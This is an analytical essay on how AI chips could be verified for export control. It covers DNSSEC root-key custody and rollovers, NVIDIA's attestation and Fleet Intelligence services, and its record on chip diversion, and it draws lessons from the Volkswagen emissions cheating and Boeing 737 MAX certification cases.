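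This resembles threshold signing, but ICANN has more control than that term suggests. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires each facility to store everything needed to activate the modules. ICANN therefore has both the modules and the cards in its own building, and locks, witnesses and records keep it from using them alone. These safeguards seem adequate for an operator that wants to keep internet users' trust, but they would be much weaker against a government willing to seize the building and force open the boxes.

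Recovery Key Share Holders, another group of volunteers, come closer to what rival states would need. Each keeps a smart card with a fragment of a key, and enough of them together can decrypt a backup of the root key after a catastrophe. ICANN can't use the backup without them. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 diagram on a US government website, would have gone further by splitting the root key, which one organisation now operates, among several organisations.

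Its record is good. IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the year to 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions in the handling of the root key.

### Replacing the key

Replacing a root key is harder than making one, because everyone who relies on the old key has to learn the new one in time. ICANN has replaced the DNSSEC root key twice since it first used one in 2010. Duane Wessels of Verisign and Roy Arends of ICANN recount the first replacement in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). It was due in October 2017, but signals from resolvers suggested that some didn't have the new key. The signals were contradictory, and some named keys that had never been in use. ICANN postponed the change for a year to investigate, and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not updated. When the change went ahead in 2018, ICANN reported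 minimal disruption and no fault that came close to the threshold it had set for going back to the old key.

ICANN generated the next replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it, because the manufacturer was ending support for the security modules and the key would have outlasted them. Wessels and Arends explain that the operators moved to another vendor's modules before generating the key now in use. Adding more key holders would not have helped, because they had all depended on the same hardware.

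ICANN generated the replacement key in April 2024, copied it to the second facility that July and published it in January 2025. Most resolvers can then learn it automatically. They accept the new key after observing it for a period under the old key's signature, as IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains. When it announced the plan, ICANN (2026) warned operators with older software or manual settings to check their systems, since a resolver without the new key could stop finding internet addresses.

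The new key began signing on 11 October 2026, at 14:00 UTC. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected, so it is too early to say how much trouble the change caused. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April, completing a three-year process.

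A regulator would need similar patience with AI chips, and might face worse obstacles. A chip that was in a warehouse or cut off from the network during the changeover would still accept only the old key when it came back. Some chips might be unable to change keys at all. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small licence-checking circuits spread across a chip, using public keys fixed in permanent memory at the factory. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but if the private licence key leaked, chips already sold could not switch to a new public key. A designer could reduce this risk by building in several public keys and giving the spare private keys to different holders.

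The DNSSEC method also suits a planned replacement better than an emergency. Resolvers accept the new key because the old key has signed it, so a thief with the old key could try to introduce their own successor. The observation period gives operators a chance to notice the attempt. In a chip dispute, the parties would also have to agree which successor was genuine, and a 2-of-2 group whose members were accusing each other of the theft might never agree.

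### Signs of a bad division

The clearest warning sign is one party both writing the rule and checking compliance. That party can interpret an unclear rule generously for a friend, or revise the rule after an embarrassing result, and nobody else can show that the standard has changed. A government may have good reasons to do both jobs, but then an outside body should keep dated copies of the rule and be able to repeat a sample of the checks.

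It is also a bad sign if key holders can change the sharing arrangement as easily as they approve routine work. Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the rules for accepting later updates. This is useful when a holder leaves or a new state joins an agreement. But if three of five holders can approve any update, they can also remove the other two and lower the requirement to one signature. Changes to the list of holders should need more signatures than a routine patch, even though that makes them easier to block.

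A chip can stop reporting without anyone looking for it, even if the chipmaker certified it correctly, the verifier checked every report it received and the regulator punished every failure it heard about. One party must be responsible for investigating missing reports. If the party that punishes is also the only one with the evidence, a wrongly accused owner has nowhere to appeal. The owner should be able to have someone else repeat the check before its chips are switched off.

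## The chipmaker as verifier

NVIDIA already runs most of a system for verifying its own chips, and in November 2026 it announced that some customers would have to use that system. Any other verifier would have to build on the system or replace it, so it matters how much of it an outsider can check.

### Three services under one root key

NVIDIA runs three services to check the chips it certifies. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is the verifier, and the other two provide reference values and certificate status.

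NVIDIA creates the reference values whenever it builds a driver or the card's start-up firmware. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the reference-value service explains that the company signs the lists of these values and hosts them outside its customers' systems, so that someone who breaks into a data centre can't change them there. The lists cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the driver's microcode and the GPU's state while it runs. They also cover proprietary structures called "signed opaque data". An outside examiner could confirm that these structures match NVIDIA's list but would need NVIDIA to explain what they mean.

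NRAS compares a GPU's report with the list of reference values and issues a signed result. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS says the service runs in an attested enclave, a protected environment that can prove which software it is running. The enclave helps protect NRAS from an intruder in the cloud that hosts it, but it does much less for someone who distrusts NVIDIA, because NVIDIA still chooses the reference values.

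Anyone who runs the verifier locally has to give it a file of reference values, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. A regulator could run the local verifier on a copy of a GPU's report to find out whether NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) had passed firmware that didn't match those values. This check would not catch harmful firmware if NVIDIA had included its values in the file.

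The title of NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows that the company recommends NRAS. That is reasonable for a customer who fears that an intruder has taken over its servers, but a regulator who wants to know whether NVIDIA is honest also needs the local tool.

NVIDIA describes a set-up in which Trustee, like Intel's service, leaves the check to NRAS. Trustee is a program that customers can run to release secrets only to machines that pass attestation. The customer decides which secrets to release, but NVIDIA still decides whether the GPU passes.

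NRAS also gives NVIDIA a rough idea of where chips are, because the company collects the IP address a request comes from and the GPU's unique identity. NVIDIA says it deletes this data when it no longer needs it to provide, secure or debug the service. An owner could mislead NVIDIA about a chip's location by routing the request through another country.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is a free NVIDIA service for monitoring the GPUs in a data centre. The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends data to a service that NVIDIA hosts. Most of this is maintenance data, such as temperature, power use, memory errors and how busy each GPU is. NVIDIA says that once a day, or on request, the agent also collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The operator then sees a pass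 or a fail on its dashboard. The agent can only read data, so NVIDIA can't use it to stop a chip.

NVIDIA publishes the agent under the Apache 2.0 licence (NVIDIA, 2026), which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code, so an operator can check what the agent sends before installing it. But the agent depends on other programs, and at least one may not be open to inspection, since NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide lists a GPU-management package with "proprietary" in its name. An operator also can't learn from the published code what NVIDIA does with the data it receives.

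Open code has a drawback in an inspection because a dishonest operator can change the agent. A modified agent could not forge the GPU's measurements, which the GPU signs itself, but it could probably still send false temperatures or a false location label.

Press accounts disagree about when the tool appeared, mainly because some date it from the first announcement and others from general release. NVIDIA's own pages, with dates from the trade press where NVIDIA gives none, suggest this order:

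| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVIDIA announces an optional service still in development and invites customers to an early-access programme, with attestation among the features |
| April 2026 | Version 1.2.1 of the open-source agent |
| May 2026 | General release for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, with attestation on the last two |
| After May 2026 | Version 1.4 adds the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips; version 1.5 adds inventory reports signed by NVIDIA |

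Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) covered the announcement on 14 December, when NVIDIA still described the agent as "slated to be open sourced". Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) covered the general release on 13 May. The version numbers come from the undated release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. But version 1.4 must have followed the general release, because NVIDIA's post on that release doesn't include the older chips.

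Attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips, and only when they are not in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data while the GPU processes it. This leaves out many of the chips smugglers have wanted. According to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware), the non-profit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs moving through regional trade routes. All of these predate Blackwell. Fleet Intelligence can list such chips and record their temperature, but it has no signed proof of their identity.

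### How it infers location

It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence locates a chip. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says the software estimates location from the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as internet addresses can be located. That offers limited reassurance, because Ye and colleagues found many wrong positions in a commercial database of addresses.

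NVIDIA's manuals describe a simpler method. In the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator sorts its machines by hand into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Later versions take the zone from the agent, but the operator can still choose it. The *Usage* guide gives the command that sets the zone when a machine enrols, and a later command can overwrite that zone. The release notes mention a location field but don't mention adding a timed check.

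The manuals and the press may both be right, if NVIDIA estimates location from timings on its own servers and shows the operator's label alongside. The timings would be much stronger evidence. A "Malaysia" label records only what the operator claims, whereas a signed reply that reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within a few milliseconds would be hard to produce from Shanghai. BIS should ask which kind of evidence a report contains before accepting it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not said how it will verify location in the audits.

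NVIDIA's own product is some evidence that a chip's location can be checked. It is still unclear how precise the check can be, and whether it works against an owner who wants to defeat it.

### The requirement of November 2026

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, which is little use against smugglers because they can decline to install it. NVIDIA first added pressure through its partner programme. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips.

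On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the US Commerce Department can check the identity and location of their chips in audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

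Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. The choice of chip generations matters a great deal. The audits will include many GPUs that the tool can't attest if the requirement covers Hopper chips, but will leave out a provider's older GPUs if it covers only Blackwell and newer chips.

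NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company also says tens of millions of its GPUs are in service, so coverage would be about 1% at most. That total may include chips that the export rules don't restrict, and coverage should rise as neoclouds enrol. Even so, NVIDIA's own cloud business alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, more than the 100,000 that NVIDIA gives as the tool's minimum coverage.

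The audits seem to follow the passport route. The customer collects evidence with NVIDIA's tool, NVIDIA judges it, and the customer passes the result to BIS. NVIDIA's signature on an inventory report stops the customer from editing it afterwards, but doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the operator can filter a report by zone, group or tag. BIS would have to insist on an unfiltered report and compare its chip count with the number the customer bought.

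NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* describes signed reports that would help an auditor by showing when each machine enrolled and, if the operator has removed it, when that happened. A provider that removed 200 servers the week before an audit would have to explain where they went. However, the operator can set how long the service keeps its data (365 days by default in version 1.1), so BIS might want to set a minimum.

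BIS could also read the records itself instead of relying on reports that the customer chooses to send. Fleet Intelligence lets other programs read its data with an access key, and operators can limit what a key permits, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A provider could give BIS a read-only key as a condition of its export licence. BIS could then check the records at any time and see failures as they happened, though NVIDIA would still have processed the data.

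### What the chipmaker can do soonest

The main argument for the chipmaker is that it can act before anyone else is ready. NVIDIA holds the root key and the firmware-signing key, and the check it needs for Blackwell chips is already in use. About six months after the general release, it could announce a requirement for companies in many countries at once without a new law or treaty, because neoclouds depend on it for chips.

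NVIDIA can use the same leverage to act on suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that the company cut its list of approved buyers, called customers and sent inspectors to check whether their businesses were genuine. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, it also told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A government agency might need months to gather evidence for a comparable step. But acting this quickly can harm honest buyers in those four countries, who have no obvious way to appeal.

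The chipmaker's knowledge of its hardware also helps it work out why a chip has stopped reporting. Fleet Intelligence records the errors that a GPU produces as it fails and groups them by likely cause. A missing GPU that had produced memory errors for three weeks has probably broken, whereas 64 healthy GPUs disappearing on the same night would warrant a site visit. A smuggler could use a modified agent to fake some errors, but faking them convincingly for hundreds of chips would take skill.

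NVIDIA can also recognise mistakes in its own software. Version 1.3 of Fleet Intelligence fixed a fault that had caused it to report duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. Two chips with the same serial number could look like a forgery to an auditor. NVIDIA's engineers could trace the duplicate to the fault and clear the owner. But the owner would be asking NVIDIA to admit its own mistake, so someone else should be able to examine the records in a dispute.

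Customers may have a commercial reason to dislike the arrangement. A neocloud that installs the agent shows NVIDIA how busy its machines are, hour by hour. NVIDIA runs its own GPU cloud and may also be negotiating with the neocloud over the price of its next order. A public agency would have less to gain from the same data.

### NVIDIA's record on diversion

NVIDIA has been able to look for smuggling for years, so its public statements are some evidence of how it would report bad news about its own sales. Infobae reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, previously said there was no evidence of chip diversion. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the accuracy of the company's statements about diversion. She pointed to several US prosecutions over alleged schemes to move NVIDIA products to China through Malaysia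 and elsewhere.

Those prosecutions are allegations, but the evidence from a data centre in Shanghai is harder to dismiss. Bloomberg found evidence of restricted Blackwell GPUs there, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. This shows that buyers in China could obtain chips from a generation that NVIDIA can attest, though not who moved the servers or whether NVIDIA knew. If the Malaysian customer had enrolled the servers in Fleet Intelligence, their disappearance might at least have prompted questions.

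Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a more direct test of NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, and that the United States and Singapore have been investigating the company for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang called NVIDIA's dealings with it "completely normal" and said his company had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed deployed.

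A complete count of the chips could be strong evidence. It would need to list every serial number sold, the place where an inspector found each chip and the date of the visit. The dates matter because a company with several data centres could move servers from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. Someone other than the chipmaker would also have to repeat part of the count. Without such a record, outsiders have only the chipmaker's word that a very large customer did nothing wrong, and the chipmaker would lose a great deal of business if the count showed otherwise.

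Huang also had a conflict of interest. When he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, members asked about NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of lying to justify chip sales to China, which is an allegation rather than a finding. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the hearing would begin a "quest for facts". The conflict matters even if it never affected a sale, because a verifier's staff should not have to wonder whether a customer is close to their chief executive.

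NVIDIA's new structure makes compliance only partly independent of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The company had said its new chief compliance officer would report to a board committee. It now says the officer will report to Huang and the board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The chief security officer and a new vice president for national security will also report to Huang. But the compliance teams report to a committee on export controls that the board created in November, so they can bypass Huang if its members are willing to challenge him. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, told reporters it was still unclear how much of the change was "theater".

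These concerns are about what NVIDIA chooses to investigate and how soon it tells anyone. They don't suggest that it has ever falsified an attestation. But NRAS can only vouch for chips that are enrolled, and NVIDIA decides which customers have to enrol. The chipmaker may therefore be trustworthy when it checks signatures but a poor choice to decide whose chips need checking. A regulator can address this by deciding for itself which customers must enrol and receiving the sales records directly.

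### Checks by other companies

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on NVIDIA alone could use other companies. Each can do part of the verification, but most still need something from NVIDIA.

| Who checks | What NVIDIA no longer controls | What still depends on NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or regulator with the local tool | The comparison | Device certificates and reference values |
| Another company's service that forwards to NRAS | What follows from the result | The check as well as its inputs |
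| Cloud company with its own records | The inventory and the access logs | Very little |
| Independent location company | The landmarks and the timings | The chip's certificate and the code that signs the reply |

A cloud company knows its own buildings better than NVIDIA does. It has delivery records, maintenance logs and a list of who rented each machine. These records could show whether a customer in a forbidden country is using the chips remotely, which attestation can't show. But in an export case the cloud company is often the inspected party, so its records are useful mainly for comparison with another source. A large company with many customers has more to lose from a false record than a new firm with one data centre and one client.

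The cloud company's tenants could provide such a comparison. Fleet Intelligence is open to tenants as well as owners, and a tenant that rents a whole server has its own reasons to check that the GPU is genuine. An auditor could investigate if the cloud company's inventory lists a GPU as idle while a tenant has paid to use it all month. This would not help if the company and the tenant were cheating together.

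Rival chipmakers such as Intel and AMD have the skill to judge NVIDIA's firmware, but they would gain if NVIDIA's chips failed, and NVIDIA would be reluctant to show them its code. So they would be better as expert witnesses in a dispute than as routine verifiers.

Independent location companies may be the most promising commercial alternative, because they need little help from NVIDIA. A company could place landmark servers near the data centres it covers and run the location check itself. It would still use NVIDIA's certificate to confirm that the reply came from the right chip. Even if NVIDIA lied about the certificate, it could not change when the reply reached the company's server.

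NVIDIA would still affect how accurate the timings are, because a GPU takes time to sign its reply. Suppose a reply arrives after 30 ms, of which the GPU spent 20 ms signing. If the location company counts all 30 ms as travel, it can say only that the chip is within 3,000 km. If it subtracts the 20 ms, the limit falls to 1,000 km. But if it subtracts 25 ms by mistake, it will put the chip within 500 km when the true limit is 1,000 km. The company could measure the signing time on its own GPUs, but would have to repeat the measurement whenever NVIDIA changed the firmware. NVIDIA could make the job much easier by offering a fast signing function that any approved company may use, and a regulator could require it to.

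If chip owners choose the location company and pay its fee, strict companies will lose business to lenient ones. The regulator could instead collect a fee from owners and assign a company to each data centre. It could also have a second company repeat some of the timings from different landmarks, which would expose a company that had been passing chips without checking them.

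## Lessons from Volkswagen's emissions tests and Boeing's self-certification

Carmakers and aircraft makers have long produced much of the evidence that their own products comply with the law. NVIDIA would be in the same position if governments relied on its attestations. Regulators approved Volkswagen diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in official tests, and they approved Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner whose software contributed to two fatal crashes.

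### How Volkswagen passed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), an air pollutant, a car may emit. Volkswagen tested its own cars and sent the results to the EPA, which repeated some of the tests in its own laboratory. Volkswagen and the EPA both ran the cars on rollers through the same published sequence of speeds, so Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what the test would look like.

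The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars turned the emissions controls on during a test and off in normal driving, according to an EPA release reprinted in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It recognised a test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The EPA's staff were independent of Volkswagen and their instruments worked, but they repeated the test the software was built to recognise.

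The discovery began outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. The university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 but received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on varied routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

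On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A BMW, the third car tested, mostly met the standard, so ordinary driving could not explain the excess. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

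The university published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little to help. It admitted the deception only when the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In slides, West Virginia University (2019) credits California's regulator with having "carried the torch" after its study, and says that luck played a major role.

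On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation for cars from model years 2009 to 2015, whose emissions were up to 40 times the standard (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

A week after the notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software, and it declined to tell manufacturers what the new tests would be.

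### What Europe changed

In the European Union, a national authority approves each car model, and the approval is valid in every member state. Test houses carry out or witness the tests. Manufacturers chose and paid the test house, and could choose which country's authority to apply to. A test house known for strictness risked losing customers to less strict competitors.

Europe already had evidence that laboratory results were misleading. ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km and found that NOx emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. The European data came almost entirely from members of the European Commission's own working group on road testing. But high emissions on the road don't prove fraud, because an honestly designed engine can also perform badly outside test conditions.

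Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a road test, in which they were at first allowed to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx. Since September 2020, Regulation 2018/858 has also required EU member states to check cars already on sale. Each must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered the year before, so a country that registers two million must test 50. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

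The Commission had also proposed to end direct payments from manufacturers to test houses. The final law relied mainly on closer supervision instead, and a manufacturer can still hire the test house that tests its cars. This makes the later checks important, because they can catch what a lenient test house missed.

### How Boeing's software passed

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft and approves each design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing pays these delegates, although they legally represent the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that delegates used to deal regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under a programme created in 2005, Boeing appointed its own delegates, and its managers handled most communication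 between them and the FAA's engineers. The FAA then had fewer enquiries to handle, but it also had less direct contact with the people most likely to know about a problem.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical features for itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, including work on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that it had at first kept.

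MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, to offset the effect of the MAX's larger engines on its handling. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots, most of whom didn't know the system existed, tried to raise it.

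The committee compared what Boeing's staff knew with what they told the FAA:

| Date | Inside Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that the four delegates who knew told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and training; a delegate agrees | The committee found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA the reason |
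| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who don't know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | A delegate raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate doesn't tell the FAA |

Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds, so the simulator result should have called the design into question. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, 189 on the first flight and 157 on the second.

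Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's own inspector general reached similar conclusions in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). That report found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's structure didn't give its delegates enough independence. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so following it more strictly would not have been enough.

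Boeing had evidence that its delegates felt pressured while it was certifying the MAX. In its internal survey of 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey figures don't show whether delegates gave in to the pressure. The House committee also describes FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance over lightning protection on the 787, so a delegate who spoke up could not be sure that the FAA would act.

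### What the FAA took back

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the FAA a say in who becomes a delegate. Delegates can speak to FAA staff directly, and managers who interfere with delegates' work face penalties. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical system, it must also check the assumptions about pilots' reactions that the system relies on.

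The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. The 787 decision followed production faults. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), from the aviation blog View from the Wing, recounts an attempt to return this power in 2023. The inspector general found that officials had no objective criteria for returning it and had based their decision on the 787 on only three inspections.

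From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA (2025)). The agency also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years from June 2025. After inspections in Boeing's weeks and its own had produced comparable findings for eight months, the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA (2026)).

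Having both parties do the same job for a while is a sensible way to decide whether to trust one of them with it, but the job here was inspecting finished aircraft. As Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority* (2026) points out, an airworthiness certificate is different from approval of a design, and MCAS was a design problem. Eight good months on the production line are little evidence of whether a delegate would now report another design problem like MCAS. The auditors list two of their 14 recommendations as still open, including one on how the FAA should handle new technology in an old model.

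### Deception and lost understanding

The two failures need different remedies. The EPA understood its rule and its test, but Volkswagen deceived it. More staff running the same test would have found nothing, whereas a small team found the problem with a different test. The FAA no longer understood what it was approving. It needed someone who knew that MCAS depended on one sensor and would ask what happened when that sensor failed.

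Boeing's case also involved deception. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. But deceiving the FAA was easier because the FAA's own engineers knew so little about MCAS.

Attestation alone would have missed both problems. Volkswagen itself installed the cheating software, and its cars carried the same code in the laboratory and on the road, so a signed measurement of that code would always have matched Volkswagen's reference values. The MAX's computers were also running the software Boeing intended.

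### The case for delegation

Delegating certification work to aircraft manufacturers has a mostly good record. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and other countries' regulators use it too. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death, in a country with more than 10 million commercial flights a year.

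The FAA also lacks the staff to take over certification. According to View from the Wing, the agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. It argues that the FAA can't reproduce the manufacturer's expertise. If the FAA tried to check everything itself, it would probably approve aircraft more slowly and might understand them less well.

This is a strong argument against abolishing delegation, but a weaker one for the form delegation took at Boeing. The safety record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and many of the aircraft in it predate the 2005 programme. The House committee argues that the record encouraged complacency. The FAA also had an option between doing everything itself and accepting Boeing's word. Its original plan was to delegate familiar work and keep new features for its own engineers, who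 would then have reviewed MCAS.

A chip regulator could divide the work in the same way. The chipmaker could test routine firmware changes, and the regulator or its laboratory could examine any change to the code that signs reports, answers location checks or counts computation. The chipmaker should not decide which changes are routine, because Boeing's staff avoided scrutiny by presenting MCAS as part of an older system.

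### Rules for checking chips

The West Virginia study shows the value of a second measurement that the maker doesn't control. Independent landmarks can provide one for a chip's location. To check its workload, a regulator could compare the chip's own counters with the data centre's electricity meter. A thousand GPUs rated at 700 watts each can draw 700 kW. If their counters showed them idle all week while the meter showed 600 kW going to them, the regulator should investigate. The comparison would be cruder than an exhaust reading, because power use doesn't reveal what a chip is computing.

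The second measurement should also look like ordinary use, because Volkswagen's software would have defeated any test it could recognise. Once chips can count their own operations, a regulator could rent some of them through a cloud company under an ordinary business name and run a job of known size. If the job took 10²⁰ operations and the counter showed half that, the regulator would know the counter was wrong.

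The number of chips an inspector must test depends on who might be cheating. If the chipmaker has put a dishonest counter in every chip of a model, testing one properly can expose it. For the same reason, Europe can learn a lot from testing a few dozen cars. Smuggling affects only some chips, so detecting it takes a larger sample. If an owner has diverted 1% of a large fleet, a random check of 50 chips will miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector would have to check about 300.

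The experience with Europe's test houses and Boeing's delegates is a reason not to let chipmakers choose or pay whoever checks their chips. A regulator that collects the fees and assigns the work for location companies could do the same for the laboratories that examine firmware and keep reference values. If governments accept each other's results, chipmakers and owners can take their business to the most lenient country, as carmakers could in Europe. Each country should therefore be free to repeat another's check and reject the result.

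An outside funder can have its own agenda. ICCT works for cleaner transport, and a critic could have accused it of wanting the cars to do badly. The finding was persuasive because the university published its measurements and California's regulator then ran its own tests. A study of chips by a rival manufacturer or a campaign group could be just as useful if it published its measurements and a regulator followed up with its own tests.

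Engineers who find a problem need a way to report it that doesn't go through their managers. Boeing's delegates raised several of the right concerns inside the company but didn't take them outside it, and often no rule required them to. A chip regulator should let the engineers who write and sign firmware contact it directly, and should punish retaliation. A direct route matters at a company such as NVIDIA, where the officers responsible for compliance report partly or wholly to the chief executive. The law should also list what the company must disclose, such as a leaked key, a counter that reads low or a chip that passed when it should have failed, so that engineers who report these problems are complying with a duty rather than accusing their employer.

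A regulator can use reports only if its staff understand them. An international review cited by the House committee found that 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates, or one for every 33. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. A chip regulator can have a smaller workforce than the chipmaker, but it needs a few people who can read firmware, ask what happens when a component fails, and refuse approval if the answer is poor. Managers who overrule these staff should have to record their reasons.

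Finally, the regulator needs an approval it can withhold. Volkswagen confessed when it faced having no 2016 diesel models to sell, after road tests alone had failed to make it do so. An exporting government could refuse licences for a chipmaker's next model until the company explained a discrepancy in the current one. This threat is much more credible than a threat to shut down chips that innocent customers already use.

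### Where the comparison fails

Nobody can exactly repeat an exhaust reading, which describes one car on one day. But a regulator, a foreign government and a court can each check the signature on the same chip report and compare its measurements with the reference values, even years later, so a verifier that passed a bad report would leave evidence of its mistake. Firmware measurements also change whenever the code does, so the keeper of the reference values would notice if a chipmaker redesigned its firmware as Boeing redesigned MCAS. An expert would still have to find out what the change did.

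A report can be false even if it can be rechecked. If a counter is rigged to record half the real computation and the chip signs that number, every later check will confirm that the signature is valid, even though the figure is false.

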